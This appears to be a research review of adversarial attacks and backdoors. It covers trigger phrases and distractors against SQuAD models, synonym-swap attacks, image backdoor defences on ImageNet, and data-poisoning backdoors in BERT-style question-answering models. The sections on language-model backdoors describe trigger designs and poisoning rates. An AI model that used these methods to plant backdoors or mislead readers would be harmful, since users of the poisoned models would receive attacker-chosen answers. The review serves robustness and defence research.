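The attack uses this estimate to rank all the words in the vocabulary, tries the highest-ranked ones on the model and keeps the best. It then moves to the next position in the phrase. FGSM relies on the same linear approximation, but this attack has to check its candidates on the model because replacing a whole word is a much larger step than FGSM takes.

Wallace and colleagues made one phrase for each of four question types. Each phrase contained the answer they wanted the model to give, such as "New York" for "where" questions, surrounded by words the search had found. They used a BiDAF model to make the phrases, then tried them on three other models. The table shows how often each model gave exactly the chosen answer.

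| Question type | Questions | BiDAF | QANet | BiDAF with ELMo embeddings | BiDAF reading characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 155 | 31.6% | 14.2% | 49.7% | 20.6% |
| Who | 1,109 | 48.3% | 21.9% | 4.2% | 15.4% |
| When | 713 | 44.0% | 20.8% | 31.4% | 18.0% |
| Where | 478 | 46.7% | 9.4% | 5.9% | 9.4% |

Their abstract gives a higher figure, 72% of "why" questions. That result is for the ELMo model with a shortened phrase, which they found by removing words and checking the effect on that same model. "Why" questions are also the smallest group, so the results for the other three types are a better guide to the attack's strength.

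The phrases worked largely because the models selected answers of the right type and made little use of the rest of the question. When Wallace and colleagues cut each question down to its question word, such as "where?", the original BiDAF model gave the chosen answer every time for "who", "when" and "where" and 96% of the time for "why". The words around the answer also mattered more than the answer. Replacing "New York" with "Los Angeles" and keeping the rest of the phrase raised the success rate from 46.7% to 49.2%.

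### Swapping words in text classification

Most attacks that replace words with synonyms have used text classification instead of SQuAD. The model only has to choose from a short list of labels, so an attack succeeds as soon as the label changes. Four datasets are common:

- SST-2 has single sentences from film reviews, which are positive or negative.
- IMDB has whole film reviews with the same two labels.
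- AG News has short news items on four topics: world, sport, business, and science and technology.
- SNLI has pairs of sentences. The model decides whether the second must be true if the first is, contradicts it, or does neither.

The four datasets differ in how easy they are to attack and how meaningful a successful attack is. A long IMDB review gives an attacker many words to replace, while a sentence from SST-2 may have only one or two that express an opinion. A poor synonym usually leaves the topic of a news item clear because many other words indicate it, but is much more likely to change the correct label in SNLI. If the first sentence is "A dog is asleep", then "An animal is asleep" must be true, but "A poodle is asleep" need not be.

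*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) presented one of the early synonym attacks and tested it on IMDB and SNLI. The attack kept a population of altered texts and repeatedly combined and changed the most successful ones, as in natural selection. In a human study, people still labelled the altered texts correctly and considered them similar to the originals. Adversarial training did not protect models against the attack.

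SNLI is also unusually easy to attack with a single word. Wallace and colleagues found that putting "nobody" before the second sentence lowered one model's accuracy from 89.5% to 0.03% on pairs where the first sentence implies the second. This attack may not be entirely fair, since "nobody" could make the second sentence untrue, but "championship", which doesn't negate anything, lowered accuracy to 0.83%. Wallace and colleagues traced the effect to SNLI, where some words occur much more often with one label than with the others. Researchers still use the dataset to test such attacks, for example in *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026).

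### Do the altered texts keep their meaning?

Synonym attacks assume that the original label still fits the altered text. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* for the population-based attack and for TextFooler, a faster attack that starts by replacing the words that most affect the model's output. In one successful attack, TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The model's classification of the film review changed from positive to negative, and most readers would probably agree that the altered text is negative.

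Morris and colleagues asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the population-based attack 2.70, both well below 4 ("agree"). The earlier human study may have been more favourable because it asked about similarity. Two sentences that share nearly all their words can seem similar even if one different word reverses the meaning. The attacks also added grammatical errors to 38% of the texts.

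They then made TextFooler stricter. The new version accepted a replacement only if the two words had very similar embeddings, the whole text stayed close to the original by another automatic measure, and a grammar checker found no new errors. They used human ratings to help set the similarity limits. The table shows results for BERT, a widely used language model. Among the datasets, Yelp has customer reviews, MNLI resembles SNLI but has more varied texts, and MR has film-review sentences much like those in SST-2.

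| Dataset | Altered texts with new grammar errors, original attack | Success, original attack | Success, strict attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 52.8% | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 61.2% | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 28.3% | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | 26.7% | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | 20.1% | 95.1% | 14.8% |

People's average rating for meaning rose to about 4. The original figures had therefore greatly understated BERT's robustness to synonym swaps, though the strict limits may also have excluded some valid attacks.

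Different limits had also misled researchers about which attack was better. TextFooler had a higher published success rate than the population-based attack, but it accepted much looser synonyms, so comparing the two rates was like comparing image attacks with different perturbation budgets. When Morris and colleagues applied the same strict limits to both on MR, the population-based search succeeded 12.0% of the time and TextFooler's search 10.6%, but the population-based search needed more than a hundred times as many queries.

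A second evaluation, *Elephant in the Room* (2020), also found that most attacks fooled the classifier but often produced unnatural text and did not properly preserve the label. The same caution applies to attacks on newer models. *Target-driven Attack for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that one attack succeeded against GPT-4 on 58.4% of SQuAD 2.0 questions but 27.6% of mathematics problems. This difference does not show that GPT-4 is less reliable at reading than at mathematics unless the altered questions in both groups kept their original answers.

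### Do the 2017 findings hold for newer models?

Misleading text still lowers the scores of much larger language models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on models with 8 billion to 405 billion weights, compares their scores on SQuAD with their scores on Jia and Liang's altered version and on questions written to make models answer incorrectly. Scores on the harder sets were "substantially lower", both before and after the training that turns a language model into an assistant.

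The same report suggests that one form of overstability has become less common. The PAWS dataset tests whether a model can tell if two sentences that share most of their words mean the same thing. The Llama 3 models did about as well on it as on ordinary sentence pairs. Counting shared words may therefore no longer be the main reason large models fail on altered SQuAD paragraphs.

More plausible distractions also lower the scores of strong models. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) describes a test of GPT-4 on 250 questions that require facts from several paragraphs. Adding four fake paragraphs that together suggested a wrong chain of reasoning lowered its F1 from 91.1% to 77.0%. AddSent caused a much larger drop in 2017, although its fake text was shorter and simpler. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) reports that a language model's accuracy on medical exam questions fell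 from 35.1% to 22.8% when a retrieved document contradicted the evidence.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, are also vulnerable. *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that simple distractions reduced their accuracy by up to 60% and were most effective when placed at the end of the prompt. None of these tests includes the strongest models of 2026, which may do better.

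Small edits not meant to mislead have a weaker effect. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, replaced SQuAD paragraphs with later versions from Wikipedia's edit history, keeping only questions whose reference answers still appeared in the text. The F1 scores of 16 older models fell by at most 1% of their original value on SQuAD 1.1. The researchers then selected 234 questions on which the edits had caused such models to fail. On these, GPT-4o's score fell from 93.2% to 85.9%, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1's score fell from 87.6% to 73.9%.

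GPT-4o's loss is only 17 questions, and some of them may be faulty. Wu and colleagues had people check a similar sample from SQuAD 2.0 and found that 86% of the altered examples were valid. If the same share applies here, about 33 of the 234 questions no longer have a clear right answer, enough to explain the whole loss.

It is less clear whether retraining still protects a model only against the attack it was trained on. In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) tested ELECTRA-base, a language model with 110 million weights. Its exact match score was 85.5% on SQuAD and 68.9% on AddSent. After training that included AddSent examples, the scores were 90.7% and 89.9%, which nearly closed the gap.

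This does not answer the question Jia and Liang's modified attack raised, because the retrained model was tested on the same kind of sentence it was trained on. The scores may also be too high. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh trained on 10,570 ordinary SQuAD examples, exactly the size of the development set they used for testing. If these were the same questions, the model had already seen the answers.

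Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, also helped larger models. In *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, it raised Qwen-3-8B's score on mathematics problems with distractors added from 4.9% to 57.8%. *Adaptive Distraction* (2025) reports that fine-tuning made models considerably more robust to misleading context, while changing the instructions in the prompt helped little.

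Wu and colleagues provide the best evidence that such training can carry over to other changes. They retrained older models on SQuAD paragraphs with artificial changes to letters and words, then tested them on the real Wikipedia edits. The models became more robust to these edits, sometimes more so than after training on real edits, but they still did worse than on the original paragraphs. This test is easier than a new attack because the Wikipedia editors were not trying to defeat the retrained models.

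## Do backdoor results on small image datasets hold on ImageNet?

Simple backdoor attacks also work on ImageNet, but many defences do not, at least with the settings their designers chose. Most of the direct evidence comes from Abad and colleagues, who ran the same defences on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1k. On ImageNet-1k, only Metasift blocked the attacks and left the models accurate. But it severely reduced the accuracy of models trained on CIFAR-100, so larger images and more classes cannot fully explain why defences fail on ImageNet.

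### How BadNets works

Gu and colleagues first planted backdoors in a small convolutional network that classified MNIST digits with 99.5% accuracy. One trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, and another was a small pattern of bright pixels there. They checked that this corner is dark in every ordinary image, so no clean digit could set off the backdoor. They copied a random share of the training images, gave the copies the trigger and the attacker's label, and retrained the network on the originals and the copies.

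Gu and colleagues tested all 90 attacks that make a network label one digit as another. With the single-pixel trigger, the error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and no more than 0.09% of triggered images failed to receive the attacker's label. In a harder version, the network had to label each triggered image as the next digit up, which required recognising both the digit and the trigger. This worked on more than 99% of triggered images. Some filters in the network's first layer were apparently dedicated to detecting the trigger.

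The road-sign experiment in BadNets used 8,612 photographs of American signs rather than GTSRB. The network had to find each sign and classify it as a stop sign, a speed-limit sign or a warning sign. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note on the sign. The network misclassified between 90.3% and 94.2% of stop signs with a trigger as speed-limit signs.

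The network without a backdoor averaged 90.0% accuracy on clean signs, and the backdoored networks averaged between 87.1% and 90.2%. With the bomb trigger, however, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a customer who checked each class separately might have noticed. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. A backdoored network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

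BadNets also tested whether a backdoor survives when someone adapts the network to a new task. The experiment kept the convolutional layers of a backdoored network trained on American traffic signs and retrained the remaining layers on clean photographs of Swedish signs. The new network was 74.9% accurate on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% accurate on signs with the trigger. A network without the backdoor, adapted the same way, was 72.7% accurate on clean signs and 70.2% accurate on signs with the trigger. The backdoor had therefore survived in a weaker form. A 20-fold increase in the input weights of the neurons that responded to the trigger lowered accuracy to 45.1% on signs with the trigger and 68.3% on clean signs.

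### The usual test sets, and what "ImageNet" often means

Later researchers kept using small images. CIFAR-10 is the most common dataset in the papers Abad and colleagues reviewed, and many researchers use GTSRB for road signs. One reason is the compute needed to train on ImageNet-1k. Another is probably habit, since a researcher who wants to compare a new defence with older ones needs results on the same data.

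Two papers from 2026 still use small image datasets. *Lite-BD* presents a defence tested on CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and GTSRB. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* presents an attack tested on MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet, which it describes as a subset of ImageNet.

Experiments often use Tiny ImageNet in place of the full dataset, though it has only a fifth of the classes and much smaller images. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026), another defence paper, calls it "large-scale". In computing terms, Tiny ImageNet is much closer to CIFAR-10 than to ImageNet. One pass through its training set involves eight times as many pixel values as a pass through CIFAR-10, while a pass through ImageNet-1k at the standard 224 by 224 pixels involves about 157 times as many as Tiny ImageNet. A claim that a defence works "on ImageNet" therefore means little without the number of classes and the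 image size.

### BackdoorBench

Backdoor results are also hard to compare because researchers use different attacks, networks and poisoning rates. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, tried to fix this with shared code and a public leaderboard. They tested 12 attacks against 16 defences on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet, with four types of network and poisoning rates of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%. These settings allow 15,360 combinations, and they report 11,492 tests. In *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), other researchers describe 122,236 experiments run with a modified version of the code and its default attack settings.

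Besides clean accuracy and attack success rate, BackdoorBench has a combined score called the defence effectiveness rate:

DER = (max(0, ΔASR) − max(0, ΔCA) + 1) / 2.

ΔASR is how far the defence lowers the attack success rate, and ΔCA is how far it lowers clean accuracy, both as fractions. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. If a defence cuts attack success from 99% to 5% and clean accuracy from 93% to 90%, it scores (0.94 − 0.03 + 1) / 2 = 0.955.

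A defence that ruins a network's accuracy scores higher on harder datasets, because there is less accuracy to lose. Suppose an attack succeeds 99% of the time and a defence leaves the network guessing at random. The defence scores 0.53 on CIFAR-10, where the benchmark's ResNet starts with a clean accuracy of 93.65%, and 0.71 on Tiny ImageNet, where the same type of network starts at 57.81%.

In tests with a ResNet and a poisoning rate of 5%, most defences scored much lower on Tiny ImageNet than on the three smaller datasets. Wu and colleagues concluded that researchers need to test defences on larger datasets. Most defences easily removed BadNets, but many did poorly against Blended, an attack from the same year that mixes a faint second picture into the whole image.

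Wu and colleagues also measured how often a repaired model gives a triggered image its correct label, since a model that no longer gives the attacker's label may still give another wrong one. Recovery was best on CIFAR-10, followed by GTSRB, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which is also the order from fewest classes to most. They suggest that the right label is harder to recover when there are more to choose from. Lower accuracy on ordinary images also explains part of the effect, because a Tiny ImageNet network that gets 58% of ordinary images right would get only about 58% of triggered images right even after a perfect repair. It cannot explain the whole order, because the networks were more accurate on GTSRB than on CIFAR-10.

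### What a poisoning rate means on each dataset

At the same poisoning rate, an attacker must alter far more images in a larger dataset. A rate of 1% means 500 images on CIFAR-10 and about 12,800 on ImageNet-1k. Altering only 500 ImageNet-1k images would give a rate of 0.04%, which is below the lowest rate in BackdoorBench.

The poisoning rate of a clean-label attack also has an upper limit. The attack leaves labels unchanged, so the attacker can use only images that already belong to the target class. If that class has Nₜ of the N training images, the poisoning rate can be at most Nₜ/N, which is 1/K for K classes of equal size. A clean-label attack with one target class therefore cannot reach a 1% poisoning rate on ImageNet-1k, where even the largest class is about 0.1% of the training set.

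Dirty-label attacks have no such ceiling, but they enlarge the target class. If the attacker relabels a random share r of the training set as the target class, that class grows to about 1 + r(K − 1) times its original size, where K is the number of classes.

| Dataset | Training images | Altered images at a 1% rate | Highest clean-label rate | Size of target class after a 1% dirty-label attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
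| MNIST | 60,000 | 600 | about 10% | 1.1 times the original |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 500 | 10% | 1.1 times |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 500 | 1% | 2 times |
| Tiny ImageNet | 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.5% | 3 times |
| ImageNet-1k | 1,281,167 | 12,812 | about 0.1% | 11 times |

Poisoning 1% of CIFAR-10 would add about 9% to the target class, which could easily go unnoticed. At the same rate on ImageNet-1k, the target class would have about 14,000 images and no other class would have more than 1,300, so anyone who counted the images in each class would notice. At a 10% rate, the target class would be about 100 times its original size. These rates may still be realistic when the attacker trains the model and the customer never sees the altered data, as in BadNets, but they are much less realistic when the attacker secretly adds images to a dataset that someone else will inspect.

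Papers deal with the clean-label ceiling in different ways. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* uses a poisoning rate of 10% for most attacks, but its clean-label attack alters half of the target class on the small datasets and all of it on Tiny ImageNet. That amounts to 5% of the images in CIFAR-10 and 0.5% in Tiny ImageNet. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a default rate of 10% and also tests a clean-label attack on CIFAR-100, where a whole class is 1% of the images. If the default rate means a share of the whole training set, it cannot apply to that attack.

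Altering an entire class may also explain one of BackdoorBench's odder results. Some defences fine-tune a suspect model on a small set of clean images. On CIFAR-10, attack success against these defences first rose with the poisoning rate and then fell sharply. In one clean-label attack that Wu and colleagues examined closely, the backdoored model classified 99% of the clean fine-tuning images correctly at a poisoning rate of 5%, but only 92% at 10%. They suggest that fine-tuning changes a model more, and so damages the backdoor more, when the model fits the clean images less well. But a clean-label rate of 10% on CIFAR-10 leaves no unaltered images of the target class in the training set. The model may not have learned what that class looks like without the trigger, which could account for most of the seven-point drop.

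### How 183 papers tested their defences

Abad and colleagues reviewed papers from nine leading conferences on security and AI between 2018 and 2025, plus two popular older defences from elsewhere. They write in their conclusion that the 73% of defences tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10 used "only" those two datasets, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that most papers used three datasets.

The choice of attacks was narrow too. BadNets and Blended, both from 2017, were the most common, and the newest of the five most common attacks dated from 2021. Few papers tested clean-label attacks. About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, with a higher share at security conferences (about 67%) than at AI conferences (about 55%). That is more than the review's introduction suggests when it describes such tests as almost absent, though papers that considered an adaptive attacker did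 not necessarily test a strong attack.

Only about 48% of papers at AI conferences and 39% at security conferences reported clean accuracy, although far more reported attack success. A low attack success rate doesn't show that a defence is useful unless clean accuracy is also reported, because a defence that destroys the model also stops the backdoor. Only about 5% of papers reported how long the defence took to run, which a user would also need to know.

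### The same defences on three datasets

Abad and colleagues then ran their own tests. They trained four types of network on each dataset: ResNet-18, VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The poisoning rates were 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%, and they also ran each defence on models without a backdoor. They used five attacks:

- BadNets adds a patch of pixels.
- Blended mixes in a faint picture.
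- WaNet slightly warps the image.
- AdvDoor uses a universal adversarial pattern as its trigger.
- Narcissus is a clean-label attack.

Thirteen of the defences try to prevent, remove or block a backdoor, and another three only detect whether a model has one. Abad and colleagues ran every defence with the default settings in its published code. The 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time.

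On MNIST, two defences did well whichever trigger the attacker used. PDB, which plants a harmless backdoor to override the attacker's, kept clean accuracy near 99% and attack success below 10%. NAD, which fine-tunes a copy of the model and uses it to guide the original, was nearly as good.

The table shows averages for nine defences on the two harder datasets at a poisoning rate of 1%.

| Defence | CIFAR-100, clean accuracy | CIFAR-100, attack success | ImageNet-1k, clean accuracy | ImageNet-1k, attack success |
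|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metasift | 12.3% | 22.7% | 70.8% | 0.2% |
| NAD | 64.5% | 33.2% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| PDB | 64.8% | 36.7% | did not finish | did not finish |
| Trap and Replace | 55.2% | 18.1% | 14.6% | 2.9% |
| I-BAU | 40.2% | 24.6% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| CBD | 59.9% | 46.0% | 32.7% | 27.8% |
| BadExpert | 82.1% | 73.9% | 76.8% | 57.3% |
| Spectral Signatures | 57.9% | 63.5% | 16.0% | 84.6% |
| Scale-Up | 63.2% | 62.4% | 19.6% | 84.7% |

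Metasift is the only defence in the table with high clean accuracy and low attack success on ImageNet-1k. It looks for a subset of the training data without altered images. Its clean accuracy stayed between 70.8% and 71.1% at every poisoning rate, about the same as without a defence, and attack success never exceeded 1.4%. But on CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy was about 12%, and attack success reached 68.3% at the highest poisoning rate. Tests on CIFAR-100 alone would therefore have suggested that Metasift doesn't work.

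On ImageNet-1k, NAD had a clean accuracy of 0.1%, which is what random guessing would achieve with 1,000 classes. Its attack success was 50.0%, both on backdoored models and on models that had no backdoor, so this figure does not mean that half of the backdoor survived. The most likely explanation is that the damaged models gave the same answer to every picture, and that in half of the runs this happened to be the attacker's label.

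Abad and colleagues also measured how much each defence's attack success varied between datasets. For each experiment, they calculated

(1/|D|) Σᵢ |ASRᵢ − μ|,

where D is the set of datasets, ASRᵢ is the attack success rate on dataset i and μ is the average over the datasets. They then averaged the results over all the experiments. If a defence left attack success at 5% on MNIST, 30% on CIFAR-100 and 85% on ImageNet-1k, the average would be 40% and the score would be (35 + 10 + 45) / 3 = 30 points. Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB had the most consistent scores. But the first two achieved this on ImageNet-1k by wrecking the model, and PDB had no ImageNet-1k results to include.

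### How much do the failures prove?

The main weakness of these experiments is that they run the defences with default settings. Designers usually choose settings such as the learning rate on small datasets, and there is no reason to expect the same values to suit a network with 1,000 classes. Abad and colleagues accept that they probably underestimated several defences. They argue that defaults are the only fair and realistic choice, because a real defender does not know which attack to tune against.

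That argument holds for attack success, which a defender cannot measure without the trigger, but not for clean accuracy, which anyone with some clean labelled images can check. A user who ran NAD and got a model with 0.1% accuracy would notice at once and try a lower learning rate. The results show that the published settings do not carry over to ImageNet-1k, but it is still unknown whether the methods would work there after reasonable tuning.

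Failed runs also make the results harder to interpret. PDB and two other defences did not finish within ten hours, and some runs needed more than 300 gigabytes of memory. These time and memory demands matter in practice, but they don't show that the defences would fail to remove a backdoor. Missing runs can also distort the averages. BadExpert's clean accuracy on ImageNet-1k is higher than the networks' average of roughly 71% without any defence, possibly because its average covers a different mix of networks.

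Two attacks that worked on CIFAR-100, AdvDoor and Narcissus, failed on ImageNet-1k. Without any defence, AdvDoor succeeded on less than 0.1% of triggered images and Narcissus on less than 2%, compared with about 80% for BadNets and 85% to 91% for Blended. Narcissus plausibly failed because of the ceiling on clean-label poisoning rates, since Abad and colleagues could not match the other attacks' rates even by altering an entire class. Metasift's success on ImageNet-1k was therefore against BadNets, Blended and WaNet, which all change the labels. These experiments don't show whether it would stop a clean-label attack that worked at that scale.

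The defences are also not a random sample of the 183. Abad and colleagues chose fairly recent ones that had working code, were easy to run and together covered the main types. The success of one defence in this group is therefore weak evidence of what share of all published defences would succeed. Small differences in the table should also be treated with caution, because attack success fluctuated considerably for more than half of the defences when the researchers repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times.

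Testing defences only on small images is still inadequate. Even with generous allowances for tuning, a defence's rank on CIFAR-100 was a poor guide to its rank on ImageNet-1k, and the defences that did best on MNIST either performed very badly on ImageNet-1k or never finished running.

### A 2026 defence on ImageNet-1k

Zhu and colleagues tested their defence on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Their method, Trapping and Removing, relies on the observation that a trigger is easier to learn than an object. Before training, they add a shallow shortcut that runs alongside the main network, from the input to the final classifier. The shortcut learns the trigger first. Extra terms in the loss then push the two branches towards different answers, so that the main network learns from the ordinary images instead of the trigger. After training, they delete the shortcut, which removes the backdoor.

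During training, the combined prediction for an image x is

P(x) = wₒPₒ(x) + wₕPₕ(x),

where Pₒ and Pₕ are the class probabilities from the main network and the shortcut, and the weights wₒ and wₕ add up to 1. Each weight is proportional to how uncertain its own branch is. If the shortcut is already sure about an ordinary image, the main network gets most of the weight and therefore still has a chance to learn from it.

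On CIFAR-100, the defence cut the average success rate of five attacks from 96.18% to 0.01%, and clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. On CIFAR-10, the defence raised training time by 27%, while PDB more than tripled it, which helps explain why PDB did not finish on ImageNet-1k.

The ImageNet-1k test covered BadNets on three sizes of vision transformer. The table gives clean accuracy followed by attack success.

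| Network | Poisoning rate | No defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | 1% | 71.21% / 0.19% | 71.05% / 0.13% |
| ViT-T | 10% | 71.08% / 97.89% | 69.82% / 0.76% |
| ViT-S | 1% | 79.10% / 0.15% | 78.94% / 0.14% |
| ViT-S | 10% | 78.99% / 98.12% | 78.89% / 0.61% |
| ViT-B | 1% | 81.90% / 97.02% | 81.82% / 1.26% |
| ViT-B | 10% | 81.55% / 97.27% | 81.79% / 0.08% |

In two of the six cases there was no backdoor to remove, because about 12,800 altered images were not enough to plant one in the two smaller networks. The same number worked on the largest network. In the other four cases, the defence nearly eliminated the backdoor and reduced clean accuracy by at most 1.3 points.

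This is a good result, but the test was much easier than the one on CIFAR-10, where Zhu and colleagues used ten attacks, four of them clean-label. The attacker on ImageNet-1k also fine-tuned a network already trained on clean data. Zhu and colleagues argue that this makes defence easier, because a pretrained network already separates triggered images from ordinary ones. In their CIFAR-10 demonstration, triggered images form a fairly isolated cluster in a network pretrained on ImageNet but mix with ordinary images in an untrained one. How well the defence works when someone trains an ImageNet-1k network from scratch on poisoned data is still an open question.

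*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) shares three authors with the review, which recommends larger datasets, but it uses CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The researchers found the average direction in which the original trigger moves a network's internal values, then searched for other small image changes that both produce the attacker's label and move the internal values in that direction. After defences had reduced the original trigger's success to the level of chance, these new triggers still worked more than 90% of the time. That success rate alone does not prove that the old backdoor remained, because an adversarial search can also fool a network with no backdoor. Ordinary projected gradient descent, which aims only at the attacker's label, succeeded about as often, and the researchers report that the changes it finds can also move the internal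 values towards the region that the original trigger reaches. If the researchers are right, a low attack success rate for the known trigger can overstate how well a defence works, on small datasets as well as large ones.

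## How are backdoors in language models tested, and what part does SQuAD play?

A SQuAD model answers with a span of the paragraph instead of a class, so an attacker who wants a backdoor to produce a particular wrong answer has to make sure the paragraph contains it. Researchers have handled this in different ways. They report success rates from 79% to 99.7% on SQuAD 1.1, but they define success differently.

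Most early backdoor attacks on language models targeted only text classification, which is scored the same way as image classification. Researchers used SQuAD as a harder task that could also be scored automatically. They later moved from testing single attacks to testing large collections of clean and poisoned models, and then to testing models that write free text.

### What counts as success when the answer is a span?

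Suppose an attacker changes a paragraph and question to p′ and q′, and S is the sentence in the paragraph from which the attacker wants the model f to answer. One definition of success is that the answer lies anywhere inside S:

f(p′, q′) ⊆ S.

A stricter definition requires one fixed answer a*, which the attacker has put in S:

f(p′, q′) = a*.

Every success under the strict definition also counts under the loose one, so the strict success rate cannot exceed the loose rate on the same outputs. Suppose S and a* are both "An apple a day keeps the doctor away." If the model answers "the doctor", the attack succeeds only under the loose definition. The difference matters to an attacker who wants users to see a particular false answer, such as the address of a fake website.

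A test also needs to measure how often a model without a backdoor would give the same answer. Jia and Liang's added sentences misled SQuAD models without backdoors, so an answer from the attacker's sentence is not in itself evidence of a backdoor.

### Three attacks on SQuAD 1.1

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used the loose definition in *Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit*. The attacker publishes a tampered language model, which a victim downloads and fine-tunes for question answering. The trigger is one chosen word or a pair of words. A text generator based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, writes a fluent sentence containing the trigger, and the attacker inserts this sentence at a random place in the paragraph. The attack succeeds if the model takes its answer from the inserted sentence.

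The researchers tested BERT and XLNet, another pretrained language model of the time.

| Model and trigger | Exact match, clean paragraphs | F1, clean paragraphs | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no backdoor | 80.1% | 87.2% | |
| BERT, noun | 79.3% | 86.7% | 83.0% |
| BERT, noun and verb | 79.6% | 86.9% | 92.5% |
| BERT, noun and adjective | 79.4% | 86.9% | 87.9% |
| XLNet, no backdoor | 81.5% | 90.7% | |
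| XLNet, noun | 81.1% | 89.4% | 78.8% |
| XLNet, noun and verb | 81.3% | 89.5% | 97.1% |
| XLNet, noun and adjective | 81.2% | 89.4% | 97.5% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that trigger type had little effect, but their figures for XLNet differ by almost 19 percentage points between a single noun and a noun with an adjective.

The researchers also tested paragraphs containing only one word of a two-word trigger. Simple training on triggered examples produced many false alarms. Adding training examples with one trigger word and the correct answer raised F1 on such paragraphs by more than 18 points for BERT and 30 for XLNet with the noun-and-verb trigger. This control is useful because a model that answers from a sentence with either one or both trigger words may simply be easy to distract. If it ignores sentences with one trigger word but answers from those with both, it is probably responding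 to the trigger.

A backdoor attack can have a high success rate even when the model performs so poorly on clean data that few people would use it. When Zhang and colleagues built the backdoor with NewsQA, a dataset of questions about news articles, and tested it on SQuAD, the attack succeeded 95.8% to 98.5% of the time. But exact match on clean SQuAD paragraphs was only 58% to 59%, more than 20 points below the ordinary models in the main experiment.

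*Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) used the strict definition of success, in which the model must return exactly the fixed answer. It assumed a weaker attacker, who can alter a small part of the training data but not the model. The trigger is in the question, where look-alike characters from other alphabets replace a few ordinary letters, and the paragraph contains the fixed sentence about an apple a day. With 27 altered questions in the training data, BERT returned the fixed answer 91.12% of the time.

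A clean model would almost never answer a question about the Super Bowl or the Rhine with a proverb about apples, so nearly all of these successes must come from the backdoor. Exact match on clean questions was about 80%, close to the score without the attack. The paper gives the clean baseline as 79.74% in one place and 78.74% in another, so it is unclear whether the backdoor slightly improved the model, as the paper claims.

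In a second attack, Li and colleagues used questions written by a language model as the trigger. The BERT model learned to recognise the other model's style rather than a particular word. The attack succeeded 88.7% of the time with 50 altered questions from a simple text generator, and 98.4% with 436. With 421 questions from a more fluent generator based on GPT-2, it succeeded 91% to 92% of the time. The researchers expected this lower rate because more natural writing is harder to tell apart from ordinary questions.

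In *Punctuation Matters! Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Language Models*, Sheng, Li and colleagues (2023) marked a random sentence already in the paragraph instead of adding a new one. They changed the punctuation on either side of it to a question mark and an exclamation mark. In the altered training examples, the answer labeled correct was a noun, name or number from that sentence. They poisoned 400 paragraphs, or 2.1% of the training set, and reported a 95.06% success rate, counting any answer from the marked sentence as a success.

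Even a clean model will have some successes under this definition. If a paragraph has five sentences and the attacker marks one at random, the marked sentence will contain the true answer about a fifth of the time, and a correct answer will then count as a successful attack. Sheng and colleagues give no attack success rate for their clean model, so it is unclear how much of the 95.06% to discount. Most of it is clearly due to the backdoor, since these coincidences would account for only about 20 points if every paragraph had five sentences.

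Their model was also less accurate at answering questions. They trained it for one pass through the data, and it scored 61.67% on exact match without the backdoor and 62.40% with it, while the BERT models in the other two studies scored about 80%.

### Why the three success rates are not a ranking

| | Zhang and colleagues | Li and colleagues, look-alike letters | Sheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
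| Attacker controls | the pretrained model | part of the training data | part of the training data |
| Trigger | words in an added sentence | characters in the question | punctuation around an existing sentence |
| Success | any answer from the added sentence | one exact answer | any answer from the marked sentence |
| Reported rate | 78.8% to 97.5% | 91.1% | 95.1% |

The punctuation attack had a higher reported success rate than the look-alike-letter attack, but the look-alike-letter attack had to produce one exact answer and altered far fewer examples, so the rates alone don't show which is stronger. Of the three attacks, only the one by Zhang and colleagues had to survive the victim's own fine-tuning.

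The studies also measure poisoning rates in different units. The 2.1% in the punctuation study is a share of paragraphs, 400 of the 18,896 in SQuAD's training set. Each paragraph has 4.6 questions on average, so if the attacker altered one question in each of the 400, the rate would be about 0.5% of the 87,599 training questions. Li and colleagues count question-answer pairs, and their 27 altered questions are 0.03% of the 92,024 pairs they report in the training set. That total is higher than the official number, perhaps because their software split long paragraphs into overlapping pieces.

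A fairer comparison would run all three attacks on the same model with the same number of altered questions. It would score every output under both definitions and report how often a clean model gives the same answers.

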